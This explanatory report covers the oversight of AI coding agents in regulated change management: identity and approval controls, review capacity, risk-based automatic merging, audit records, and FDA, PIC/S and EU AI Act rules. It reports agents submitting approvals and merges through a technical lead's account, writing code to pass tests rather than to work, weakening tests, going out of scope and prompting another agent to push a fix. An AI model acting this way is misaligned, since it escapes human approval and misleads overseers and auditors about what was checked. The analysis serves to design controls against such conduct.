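Manji's first remedy is to give each agent role its own identity, so that an agent's actions no longer appear under a person's name. On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews, so the rule that counts approvals must exclude agents as well. A team can do this by listing only people as "code owners" and requiring approval from one of them. Agents can then comment, and merge changes that people have approved, but their own approvals do not satisfy the gate. Teams need to check this setting because GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able, since September 2026, to submit approvals that count towards the required number.

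Only people should hold the credentials for the accounts that approve changes, and only people should be able to change branch protection. The company should also record who decided to accept each change and which agent session carried out the decision. An agent must not be able to write the record of who decided, or it could claim that a person had agreed when no one had. An approval from an account that no agent can use would be evidence that a person agreed.

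Bashi AI has not tested these proposals. Three days after the study period ended, its agents were still using the lead's account, and 43 of the 71 merges had reached production. Manji plans to make the changes before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals that agents submitted.

Separate accounts would show who approved a change but not how much that person had examined, so Manji also recommends that a team define what an approval means. At Bashi AI, according to one engineer, it means that a person has checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but has not necessarily read every line. The infusion pump's maker might also require the approver to try the new dose check on a real pump first.

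## Which changes need a person, and how many can people review?

An approver needs time to try a change on a real pump or check it against real data. Agents write code much faster than programmers did, but people have hardly any more time to review it. A company whose agents write more than its staff can read has to limit the agents, find more reviewers or let some changes through unread.

### What happened when output doubled

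In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
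| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, but could not tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without a comment.

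The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Even a steady failure rate produces more failures as volume rises, and reversals per developer increased by an estimated 40%.

Careful review did not get faster. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because more changes skipped this kind of review.

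AI tools have also increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It estimates that adopting every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

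They explain the gap with a model in which AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. In a simplified version that gives the two equal weight, finished output is

*Y* = (½*C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more.

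Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long reviews took. Review is probably a bottleneck, but some of the gap may come from other human work, such as deciding what is worth releasing.

### Why the queue grows so quickly

Suppose a team's agents produce 60 changes a day, each 300 lines long. A person who reads 300 lines an hour, twice the pace of Fagan's inspections, needs an hour for each change, so reviewing them all takes 60 hours a day. Six reviewers with two hours a day each can read 12 changes, a fifth of the total. To review all 60 in that time, they would have to spend 12 minutes on each change and read 1,500 lines an hour.

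Changes can wait a long time for review even when a team has enough reviewers for the average workload. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and one reviewer takes the changes in order. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average wait is *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) times the average length of a review.

| Reviewer's load | Average wait before a review starts |
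|---|---|
| 50% | 1 review time |
| 80% | 4 review times |
| 90% | 9 review times |
| 95% | 19 review times |

Raising a reviewer's load from 80% to 95% of capacity adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but makes the wait almost five times as long. If a review takes an hour and the reviewer has two hours a day for reviewing, the average change waits more than nine working days at 95% load. Several reviewers sharing one queue would shorten the wait, while agents that submit their work in large batches would lengthen it. Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing.

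One solution is to have a person review every change but limit what agents may submit. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that makes small improvements to existing code. A person must review each one, and software rejects any over 100 lines. In an early trial, before the team set that limit, half of the agent's pull requests were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes. The limit works for tidying up code, but some features are hard to build in pieces that small.

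### Sorting changes by risk

Reviewers already treat some changes as safer than others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports how willing they were to accept a change without asking for an explanation once it had passed its automated checks. For low-risk cleanup, 86% were willing if a person had written the change and 74% if AI had. For changes to concurrency (how a program does several things at once), the figures were 12% and 11%, so the type of change mattered far more than who wrote it.

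A company can turn such judgements into fixed rules, such as requiring a person to review any change to payment code. It can also estimate risk from past failures. Meta scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in live systems. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

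If the team with 60 changes a day had a score that good, its reviewers could read the six riskiest changes in half their time and see 60% of the dangerous ones. If they spent all their time on 12 changes picked at random, they would see only 20%. But with the score, 40% of the dangerous changes would still be among the 54 it had not flagged.

Meta therefore combines the score with other checks. An automated coding task can merge changes without a human reviewer only if it has a 60-day record with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Each change must also have a low enough risk score and pass an AI review that finds only safe types of edit. Daily limits stop any one task from overloading the system, and people can still reject a change during a delay before it merges. Changes to code covered by US financial-reporting law always go to a person.

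The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta reversed the changes the system reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta selected these changes for being safe, so the lower rates show that the sorting works fairly well, but not how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented.

### Anthropic, Vercel and Intercom

Three other companies have published accounts of similar systems. Anthropic divides its code by risk and, according to Clinton, reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". In some codebases, every change requires a person's approval. It also lets teams approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch as low-risk.

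Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository holding several of the web company's main sites, where an AI model labels each pull request high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk, while styling, documentation, tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) count as low. Any change to more than about 100 files also counts as high risk, and a person must always review changes to certain protected files.

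Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has several AI agents check each change for different problems. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the agents do not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who ships the change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it.

| Company | Merged without a human reviewer | Reported result | Interest in the result |
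|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No share given | Current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents | Sells the AI model that does the reviewing |
| Vercel | 58% in one repository | None of 671 unreviewed changes reversed; average time to merge fell from 29 to 10.9 hours | Promotes its own AI products, which it used |
| Intercom | 19% | Downtime from faulty changes fell 35% while deployments doubled | Had set a goal of doubling its output |

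Vercel comes closest to a fair comparison because it also tracked low-risk changes that people did review. It reversed 2 of those 513 changes and none of the unreviewed ones. If review made no difference, both reversals would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time, so the result is compatible with review helping a little, harming a little or doing nothing. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones that worried them.

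Intercom reports that it reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. But agents now drive more than 93% of its pull requests, so the work left to people may be unusually difficult. The figures also compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. The fall in downtime is more meaningful because it measures actual harm, but Intercom made many other changes to its engineering in the same period.

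Vercel also has some evidence that the system gave people more time for risky changes. Reviewers went from reviewing 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and started on large, high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly any scrutiny stayed at about 12%. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the AI had correctly labelled high-risk and a person had then approved.

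### How an AI reviewer earns authority

Vercel introduced its classifier in three steps. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, while staff spent about three weeks correcting its instructions. It then posted its reasons on each pull request, where engineers could mark a label as wrong. Finally, its "low" label began to count as an approval. Vercel had decided beforehand to end the trial if reversals or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if the team came to oppose it.

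Intercom tried its agent on old pull requests, then ran a pilot on just over 100 new ones. None of the changes approved in the pilot had to be reversed. But a system whose approvals fail 2% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of no failures in 100 changes.

A trial's results also apply only to the version tested. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that the best of ten AI models caught 71.9% of known bugs in public projects, and that some newer models missed bugs that older ones had caught. A company should therefore repeat at least part of the trial when it changes the model or its instructions.

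After an automated reviewer has earned the authority to approve changes, people can check a sample of its approvals. Suppose the team with 60 changes a day classifies nine as high-risk. Reading those nine takes people nine of their 12 available hours, a load of 75%. They can use the other three hours to read three of the 51 changes that merged without human review, since nobody is waiting for the result.

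If 1% of the low-risk changes are dangerous, about ten will merge in a month of 20 working days. The reviewers will read one low-risk change in 17, so they will probably see at most one of the ten. They would need about 300 samples in a row with no dangerous change, which would take five months, to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%. Sampling can show whether the system is getting worse, but it can't replace a gate.

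Anthropic samples more heavily from risky code, which should find more mistakes for the same effort. Some of the sample should still be random, because if people use a risk score to choose what to check, they will rarely see changes that were wrongly scored as safe.

### A proposal for regulated companies

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight for industries such as banking. The level depends on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can undo the change, and how sensitive the data is.

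| Tier | Example | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower the threshold for approving a loan | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the deployment |
| 2 | Add a date filter to a banking app | Approves the deployment |
| 3 | Add automatic retries to the build pipeline | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem |

Each tier also specifies the records to keep, such as test results and the reviewer's identity. A company can move a type of task to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, if its compliance staff agree and people have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes. An incident or a new regulation immediately moves that type of task to a higher tier. Twenty deployments is not many, because a type of task that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of 20 clean deployments in a row (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36).

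Kang says that uncertain cases should go to Tier 1, but the published procedure assigns customer-facing tasks to Tier 2 before it checks how confident the classification is. A task with an uncertain classification therefore goes to Tier 1 if it is internal, but to Tier 2, which has less oversight, if it affects customers directly. This contradicts Kang's claim that greater risk never lowers the level of oversight.

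The procedure also has a gap for internal tools. A script that permanently deletes employees' personal data could end up in Tier 3, because the rules on personal data and irreversible changes apply only to code that affects customers indirectly. A company could fix the first problem by running every check and using the strictest tier that any of them gives. To fix the second, it would also have to apply the rules on personal data and irreversible changes to internal code.

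Nobody has tested the framework in a real company. Kang estimates from assumed figures that it would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of ungoverned agents. For the central estimate, Kang assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 and keep 55%. The weighted average is 91%. If half of a bank's tasks belonged in Tier 1, its agents would lose much more speed.

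### When the risk class is wrong

If people review every change the same way, each change has at least a small chance of being read carefully. Sorting by risk removes that chance for changes labeled low-risk, so misclassifying a change can matter more than making a mistake in reviewing it. Vercel's classifier labels 92% of security changes high-risk, so about one in twelve gets the "low" label, although the rule on protected files may still send some of those to a person.

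It therefore matters who assigns the class. An author in a hurry has a reason to choose a lower class, and so does an agent trying to finish its task. In aviation, a safety assessment of the whole system sets the software's level before programmers begin. A software company could have the people responsible for payments or patient safety decide which code is critical. An AI classifier could then raise a change's class but never lower it.

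A change goes to a person if Vercel's model fails to give a valid answer, but in unclear cases the model defaults to "low" risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. This default is reasonable for a website's colours but less suitable when the danger depends on code elsewhere, as it did when CrowdStrike's update used a 21st field that the sensor did not supply.

A small change isn't necessarily safe. Chung and Hassan suggest that teams might review only pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and large changes are harder to review. But the infusion pump's dose limit is a single number, and changing it could kill a patient. Intercom's agents once flagged a one-line wording change that contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A size limit is still useful for keeping changes readable.

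An agent that weakens a test can get faulty code through every later check. Changes to tests and pipelines are easy to underrate because they don't alter the product directly. Vercel counts test changes as low-risk, and Kang's example of a Tier 3 task is a change to the build pipeline. Meta is more cautious and keeps automated tasks with "test" in their name out of automatic merging.

Changes that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. At the online shop, suppose the payment service gives up if the bank does not answer within three seconds. One change makes the payment page retry after five seconds, which is harmless because the first attempt has ended by then. Another lets the service wait ten seconds for a slow bank, which is harmless if the page never retries. With both changes, if the bank takes seven seconds to answer, the page sends a second payment under a new order number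 while the first is still pending, and the customer pays twice.

AI models are not yet reliable at managing such combinations. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) gave six models queues containing 581 pull requests in total and asked them to find the important relationships, choose a large set that was safe to merge, and put it in a workable order. The models got a whole queue right in only 8 of 324 attempts. A pipeline can catch some bad combinations by testing each change together with everything ahead of it in the queue, if a test covers the case.

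Size limits can make this problem worse, since they encourage agents to split a large change into pieces that each look harmless. The FDA deals with the same problem by making manufacturers compare each new version of a device with the last version the FDA cleared. A software company could similarly record when a person last reviewed each critical part of the code and require a new review once the changes since then exceed a set amount.

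## Where does regulated change management differ from agent oversight?

The FDA's rule about comparing each version with the last one it cleared works equally well for agent-written code, because it concerns the software, not the author. Many other regulated practices depend on assumptions about who does the work and which tools they use. Some of those assumptions don't hold for coding agents, so a company can copy a practice exactly and still lose much of its protection.

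| | Regulated practice assumes | With a coding agent | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of control | A change that holds still while people examine it | The agent also acts before and after each gate | Narrow permissions and a safe way to stop the agent |
| Expected failure | Mostly honest mistakes | Some work fits the test and not its purpose | Tests that the agent cannot see or change |
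| Accountability | An author who can explain the change and face consequences | The model faces no consequences and may have no record of its reasons | A named person who answers for each agent |
| Stability | A tool that stays the same after approval | The supplier may replace the model every few months | Fixed versions and repeated evaluation |
| Evidence | Records from other people or systems | The agent may write its own record | Logs that the agent cannot edit |

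### Controlling something that keeps acting

A proposed change to the infusion pump has no effect while reviewers examine it. But the agent that wrote it may already be using the same files and accounts for another task, and rejecting the change does not stop the agent.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a closer model for controlling an agent. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, covers high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The people overseeing such a system must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state".

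Stopping an agent without causing damage can be harder than just shutting it down. Suppose an agent at the online shop is converting 100,000 order records to a new format, and somebody shuts it down halfway. Half the records are now in the new format and half in the old, and the payment service may fail on one of the formats. If the agent works on a disposable copy, a person can stop it at any moment and throw the copy away. On a live system, the team has to divide the work into small steps that each either finish completely or change nothing.

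### Honest mistakes and work shaped to the test

An honest programmer's mistakes do not depend on what the tests cover. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain such mistakes and the tests catch 90% of them. Ten faulty changes pass along with 900 good ones, so about 1.1% of the accepted changes are faulty.

Suppose another 50 of the 1,000 changes are faulty because an agent wrote them to pass the tests, leaving 850 good ones. All 50 get through, and the share of faulty changes among those accepted rises to 6.6%. Improving the tests so that they catch 99% of honest mistakes lowers that share only to 5.7%. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the agent can write its changes to pass those too.

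*Annex 22*, a draft regulation from PIC/S (the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international group of medicines inspectorates), already addresses work that fits its test too closely. It proposes European rules for AI models used in making medicines. Even if its developers are honest, a model can score well on data used to develop it and badly on anything new. The draft therefore calls for access controls on the test data, a log of who opened or changed it, and a record of how many times the company has used it. Staff who may have seen the test data should not train the model unless they work alongside a colleague who has not seen it.

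A software company could protect its hidden acceptance tests in the same way, by treating the agent as a member of the development staff and giving it no access to the tests or to notes from the people who wrote them.

### Who answers for an agent's work?

A reviewer can ask a programmer why the pump's code compares doses in micrograms, and the programmer will often remember. A model can also give an explanation, but a new session knows about the old one only from surviving notes and records, so the explanation may be a plausible guess. An employer cannot discipline a model. Taking away an agent's permissions limits future harm but does not work as a deterrent.

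Responsibility therefore has to rest with people, but companies disagree about which ones. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026) cites a survey of 200 technology leaders by the software company CloudBees. The survey found that the blame for an outage could fall on anyone from the developer who submitted the code to the chief technology officer.

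Bulda and Degtiarenko, who work for a company that sells software testing, argue that developers in regulated finance should produce AI-written code no faster than they can consciously review all of it. That would give the code a clear owner, but the team that produces 60 changes a day and has time to read only 12 would have to cut its output by four-fifths.

GitHub has a narrower rule for its own coding agent. According to Manji, approval from the person who requested the agent's work does not count towards the required reviews. The rule sensibly treats the requester as the author, who therefore cannot also be the independent reviewer. A company could apply it to every agent, so that one person answers for the change and another approves it.

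A company that buys its agent from a supplier still has to settle who is responsible. The draft PIC/S rules require a medicines manufacturer to review the documentation for an AI model even if another company trained and tested it. If the manufacturer uses generative AI for non-critical work, its own qualified staff are always responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose.

### Records that the agent did not write

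An auditor trusts a test report more if the test program produced it than if the programmer typed it. For the same reason, Manji wants the record of who approved a change kept out of agents' reach. The system that runs an agent's commands should write the command log and store it where the agent has no permission to edit it.

Aviation's links between requirements and code could expose some cheating, but only if the links are made independently of the agent. A special case for order 1001 matches no requirement, so a careful engineer who tried to link it to one would notice the problem. An agent that made its own links could attach the special case to the requirement about repeated payments.

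Records also have to last long enough for an audit. Bashi AI's transcripts disappeared after about 30 days, but a SOC 2 Type II audit typically covers six to twelve months. Without a separate archive, most of the evidence of which agent did what would be gone before the auditor asked for it.

### Are these failures new?

Manji concludes that agents "did not create new kinds of control failure" and only triggered old weaknesses more often. A person with a short script could have merged the seven pull requests as fast as the agent did. Auditors would call the technical lead's powerful account a management override risk, no matter who used it.

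Existing audit rules can also handle much of what happened. For example, Manji expects an auditor to distinguish a merge that somebody approved afterwards under a recorded emergency procedure from one that nobody ever approved. Technical remedies exist too, and branch protection worked on Bashi AI's main branch once the company stopped disabling it.

Even shaping work to pass a test is a problem that regulators faced before AI coding agents. They objected when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

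Manji's argument is convincing for approvals and merges, the actions the study examined. It is also useful in practice, because a company that believes its problem is new may buy a new product when it should take an administrator's password away from an agent.

Many controls on people work tolerably because people seldom test the controls' weak points, so a large enough increase in the frequency of changes can make an old control inadequate. Suppose a weakness causes a bad merge once in every 1,000 merges. A team that merges five changes a week would wait almost four years, on average, for the first one. After Bashi AI began enforcing its rule, it merged about 129 pull requests a week, and at that rate the average wait would be less than eight weeks.

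Agents can also fail together in a way that employees usually do not. If a company replaces the model behind 50 agents, all 50 may behave differently on the same day. After an upgrade to its model, with no change in its permissions, Anthropic's fault-finding agent asked another agent to push a fix for the first time. A company that replaced 50 programmers overnight would expect to train and supervise the new ones. Change management for ordinary software has no equivalent step for a new author.

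### What do the rules cover in late 2026?

Most new AI rules concern AI used in a product or a factory, and few concern AI that writes the product's code. The infusion pump's maker could use AI in the pump, in the factory, and in writing the pump's code.

| Where the AI is | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the product | A model in the pump that predicts overdoses | FDA guidance on change control plans; the AI Act from August 2028 |
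| In production or quality control | A camera system that accepts or rejects finished pumps | FDA guidance on software assurance |
| Writing the product's code | An agent that fixes the dose check | The ordinary rules for medical software and changes to it |

The dose check contains no AI, even if an agent wrote every line, so the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices does not apply to it. The usual requirements for testing, risk assessment and records still apply in full, and a manufacturer that reads only AI-specific rules could miss them.

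**Medical devices.** The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is final but not legally binding guidance. It covers software that manufacturers use in production or quality management, including AI tools, and leaves the testing of a device's own software to older guidance. A coding agent could fall partly within its scope. The guidance doesn't cover a pump's own code, for example, but an agent that maintains the company's official quality records may count as quality-system software.

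The FDA guidance bases the required effort on what would happen if the software failed. In one example, a program orders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The FDA does not treat this as a high process risk, because the person should catch a mix-up. If the program does the checking instead, the risk is high. By the same reasoning, an agent that drafts code for an engineer to test needs less evidence that it works than an agent that decides whether the code is safe to release.

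Manufacturers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable" failures, even unlikely ones. The FDA gives a power cut as an example. Given the cheating rates Gray Swan has published, a manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent might weaken a test.

**Medicines.** Draft PIC/S Annex 22 sets stricter limits. In critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, medicine quality or data integrity, it allows only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use large language models for such work. The draft covers AI used to make medicines, such as a model that inspects tablets, and does not directly govern an agent that writes the inspection program.

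The exclusion may not remain in the final annex. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reassess it after the 2025 consultation, in which some respondents supported generative AI, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* confirms that the annex was still a draft as of 4 November, so companies should not treat its current wording as law.

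Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law but does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses, such as credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

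Writing software is not itself among the high-risk uses that the National Law Review lists, but a general-purpose agent can do other work. If a manager asks the pump maker's coding agent to rank job applicants, the company may have moved the agent into a high-risk use without changing its code. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine.

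In finance, the SOC 2 criterion for changes requires authorisation, testing and approval no matter who wrote the code. Manji expects that if agents submit approvals through the technical lead's account, an auditor will treat those approvals as the lead's own, but no auditor has yet ruled on this. In aviation, the verification requirements and tool qualification rules apply to generated code in general, including code from agents.

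Standards for agents are at an early stage. Madatha notes that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to cover agents' identity, authorisation and monitoring. These controls apply to the actor, which existing change management mostly takes for granted.

### Could a company qualify an agent as a tool?

In aviation, a company has to qualify a code generator only if it wants to skip some checks on the generator's output. An agent writing the most critical flight software would then have to meet the strictest of the five qualification levels.

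A conventional code generator does a narrow job, such as turning control diagrams into code by fixed rules, so engineers can specify what it should do with each kind of diagram and test whether it does. A coding agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language, and it may respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing, or to the same request made in a different folder.

A company could make the agent repeatable by freezing the model and removing randomness from its output, so that identical requests always produced identical code. Engineers could then reproduce a test, but the agent might still make the same mistake every time, and they still would not know what it would do with a request they had not tested.

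Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that language models conflict with several of Annex 22's requirements. Manufacturers do not know everything that was in the training data, so they cannot prove that a model was not trained on the test data. A model's explanation of its answer may be produced after the fact, and its stated confidence does not reliably indicate how likely it is to be right.

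Testing alone would take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one task in 10,000, a company would have to run about 30,000 representative tasks without such a mistake and judge every result correctly. If the supplier replaced the model after three months, the company would have to start again.

A company therefore cannot at present justify skipping checks on critical software because it trusts the agent. It could instead qualify the tools that check the agent's work. A program that runs tests or checks a mathematical proof has a narrow job and can stay the same for years. Aviation's rules also usually set lower requirements for tools that only check. The agent can then change often, because the evidence comes from the unchanged checker.

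Madatha goes further, arguing that a component whose output varies cannot be a trustworthy control on another such component. This seems too strict, because every regulated industry relies on human reviewers, who are not perfectly consistent either. The important questions are whether a company knows how often the reviewer misses a fault and whether the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the author. An ordinary program does well on the first point, but it can still share the author's mistake, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

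If people do the checking, the company has to evaluate them too. The Annex 22 draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". It may also have to review every output. A compliance adviser writing in Pharmaceutical Online considers this harder than testing the model, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

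The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company that replaced programmers with an agent would need to know how many faults its programmers used to introduce and how many its reviewers caught. Without that baseline, it could not show that the agent was at least as good.

Partial qualification is more realistic for less critical work. The FDA advises manufacturers to assess each function of a program separately. In its example, a company that uses a spreadsheet only to record temperatures may need little beyond the supplier's own testing, but a custom formula that monitors a production process may need validation. The pump maker could likewise lightly check an agent's drafts of internal meeting notes but verify every line of the agent's dose calculations.

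### Could one plan cover future model updates?

The FDA's predetermined change control plans do not cover coding agents, but a company could write a similar internal plan that sets out the expected changes, tests and acceptance criteria in advance. When a new model arrived, staff would run the tests without having to argue about the standard under deadline pressure.

For a company that rents a coding model, the difficult part is describing the changes in advance. The maker of a tumour-detection program can do this because it decides when and how to retrain the program. The company renting a model usually learns about a new version when the supplier announces it, so its plan could list only "a newer model with unknown differences". The FDA expects much more specific descriptions. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a 2024 draft for devices in general, under which a plan should contain "only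 a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

The EU's exception is narrow for a similar reason. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system generally needs a new assessment if a change may affect its compliance or if its purpose changes. The exception covers systems that continue to learn in use, provided that the supplier determined the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. Replacing one model with another looks more like a change of software architecture than continued learning, and the recital gives a change of architecture as an example that calls for a new assessment.

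A company's internal plan for its coding agent can therefore specify the test in advance, but not the change. This makes it weaker than a real predetermined plan, because tests written for the old model may miss a new kind of behaviour. The plan is still useful if the company keeps checking the agent's output independently and starts every new model with fewer permissions than the old one had.

Under the Annex 22 draft, a manufacturer should document and assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and fully justify any decision not to retest. For a coding agent, this suggests the following triggers.

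| Change | Reason for concern | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | Cheating rates differ greatly even between models from one company | The full evaluation |
| A new agent program around the same model | The same model went out of scope far more often in Claude Code than in OpenHands | The full evaluation |
| New standing instructions | One sentence about which code the system accepts was enough to make many agents cheat | Tests for cheating and for staying within limits |
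| New tools or permissions | The agent may gain a route to live systems, possibly through another agent | Tests of everything the agent can reach |
| A new type of work | Earlier results may not apply | Tests on the new type of work |
| An incident or a rise in rejected changes | The earlier result may no longer hold | Tests related to the failure, then a wider sample |

Companies often leave agents' instructions outside change control. Madatha examined 6,145 configuration files for agents in public repositories and found that developers had saved 58% of them only once. About one in ten was an exact copy of a file in an unrelated repository. These figures do not prove neglect, because many of the files were new and some may not have needed revision. But the files instruct software that can edit code and run commands, and a copied file may contain rules that nobody at the company using it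 has considered.

When an AI tool is used for a new type of work, the change is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. The Pharmaceutical Online article describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate how serious production problems were. The company had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site and then also used it at a packaging site. The tool looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and rated every problem there low or medium, although some were high-risk. Quality staff approved each rating because each looked reasonable. They found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

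The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. A software team could do the same before moving an agent from the shop's web pages to its payment service. It could also look across several hundred approved changes for patterns that a reviewer who sees one pull request at a time would probably miss, such as the agent editing tests unusually often in one part of the code.

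The repeated evaluation has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose the old model cheats in 1% of runs, and the company wants to reject a new one that cheats in 4%. If it runs 100 tasks and allows at most one case of cheating, the worse model will pass about 9% of the time, and a model as good as the old one will fail about 26% of the time. With 500 tasks and a limit of ten cases, both error rates fall to about 1%.

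Repeating the test until the agent passes defeats its purpose. If staff reword the instructions after each failure without improving the agent, the worse model's chance of passing at least once rises from 9% in one round of 100 new tasks to about 37% in up to five such rounds. Reusing the same tasks is even riskier because staff can fit the instructions to them. The Annex 22 requirement to record how often a company has used its test data would reveal both practices. A plan should also limit the number of attempts and specify what happens when a model reaches that limit. For example, the company could keep the old version or have people review all of the new one's work.

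A medical device maker can usually keep producing the version that the FDA cleared, but a company that rents its model may lose access to the old version once the supplier decides to withdraw it. The company can ask for advance notice in the contract and test a second supplier's model beforehand. If it has done neither, it may have to either use a model it has not evaluated or stop the agents until it has evaluated one.
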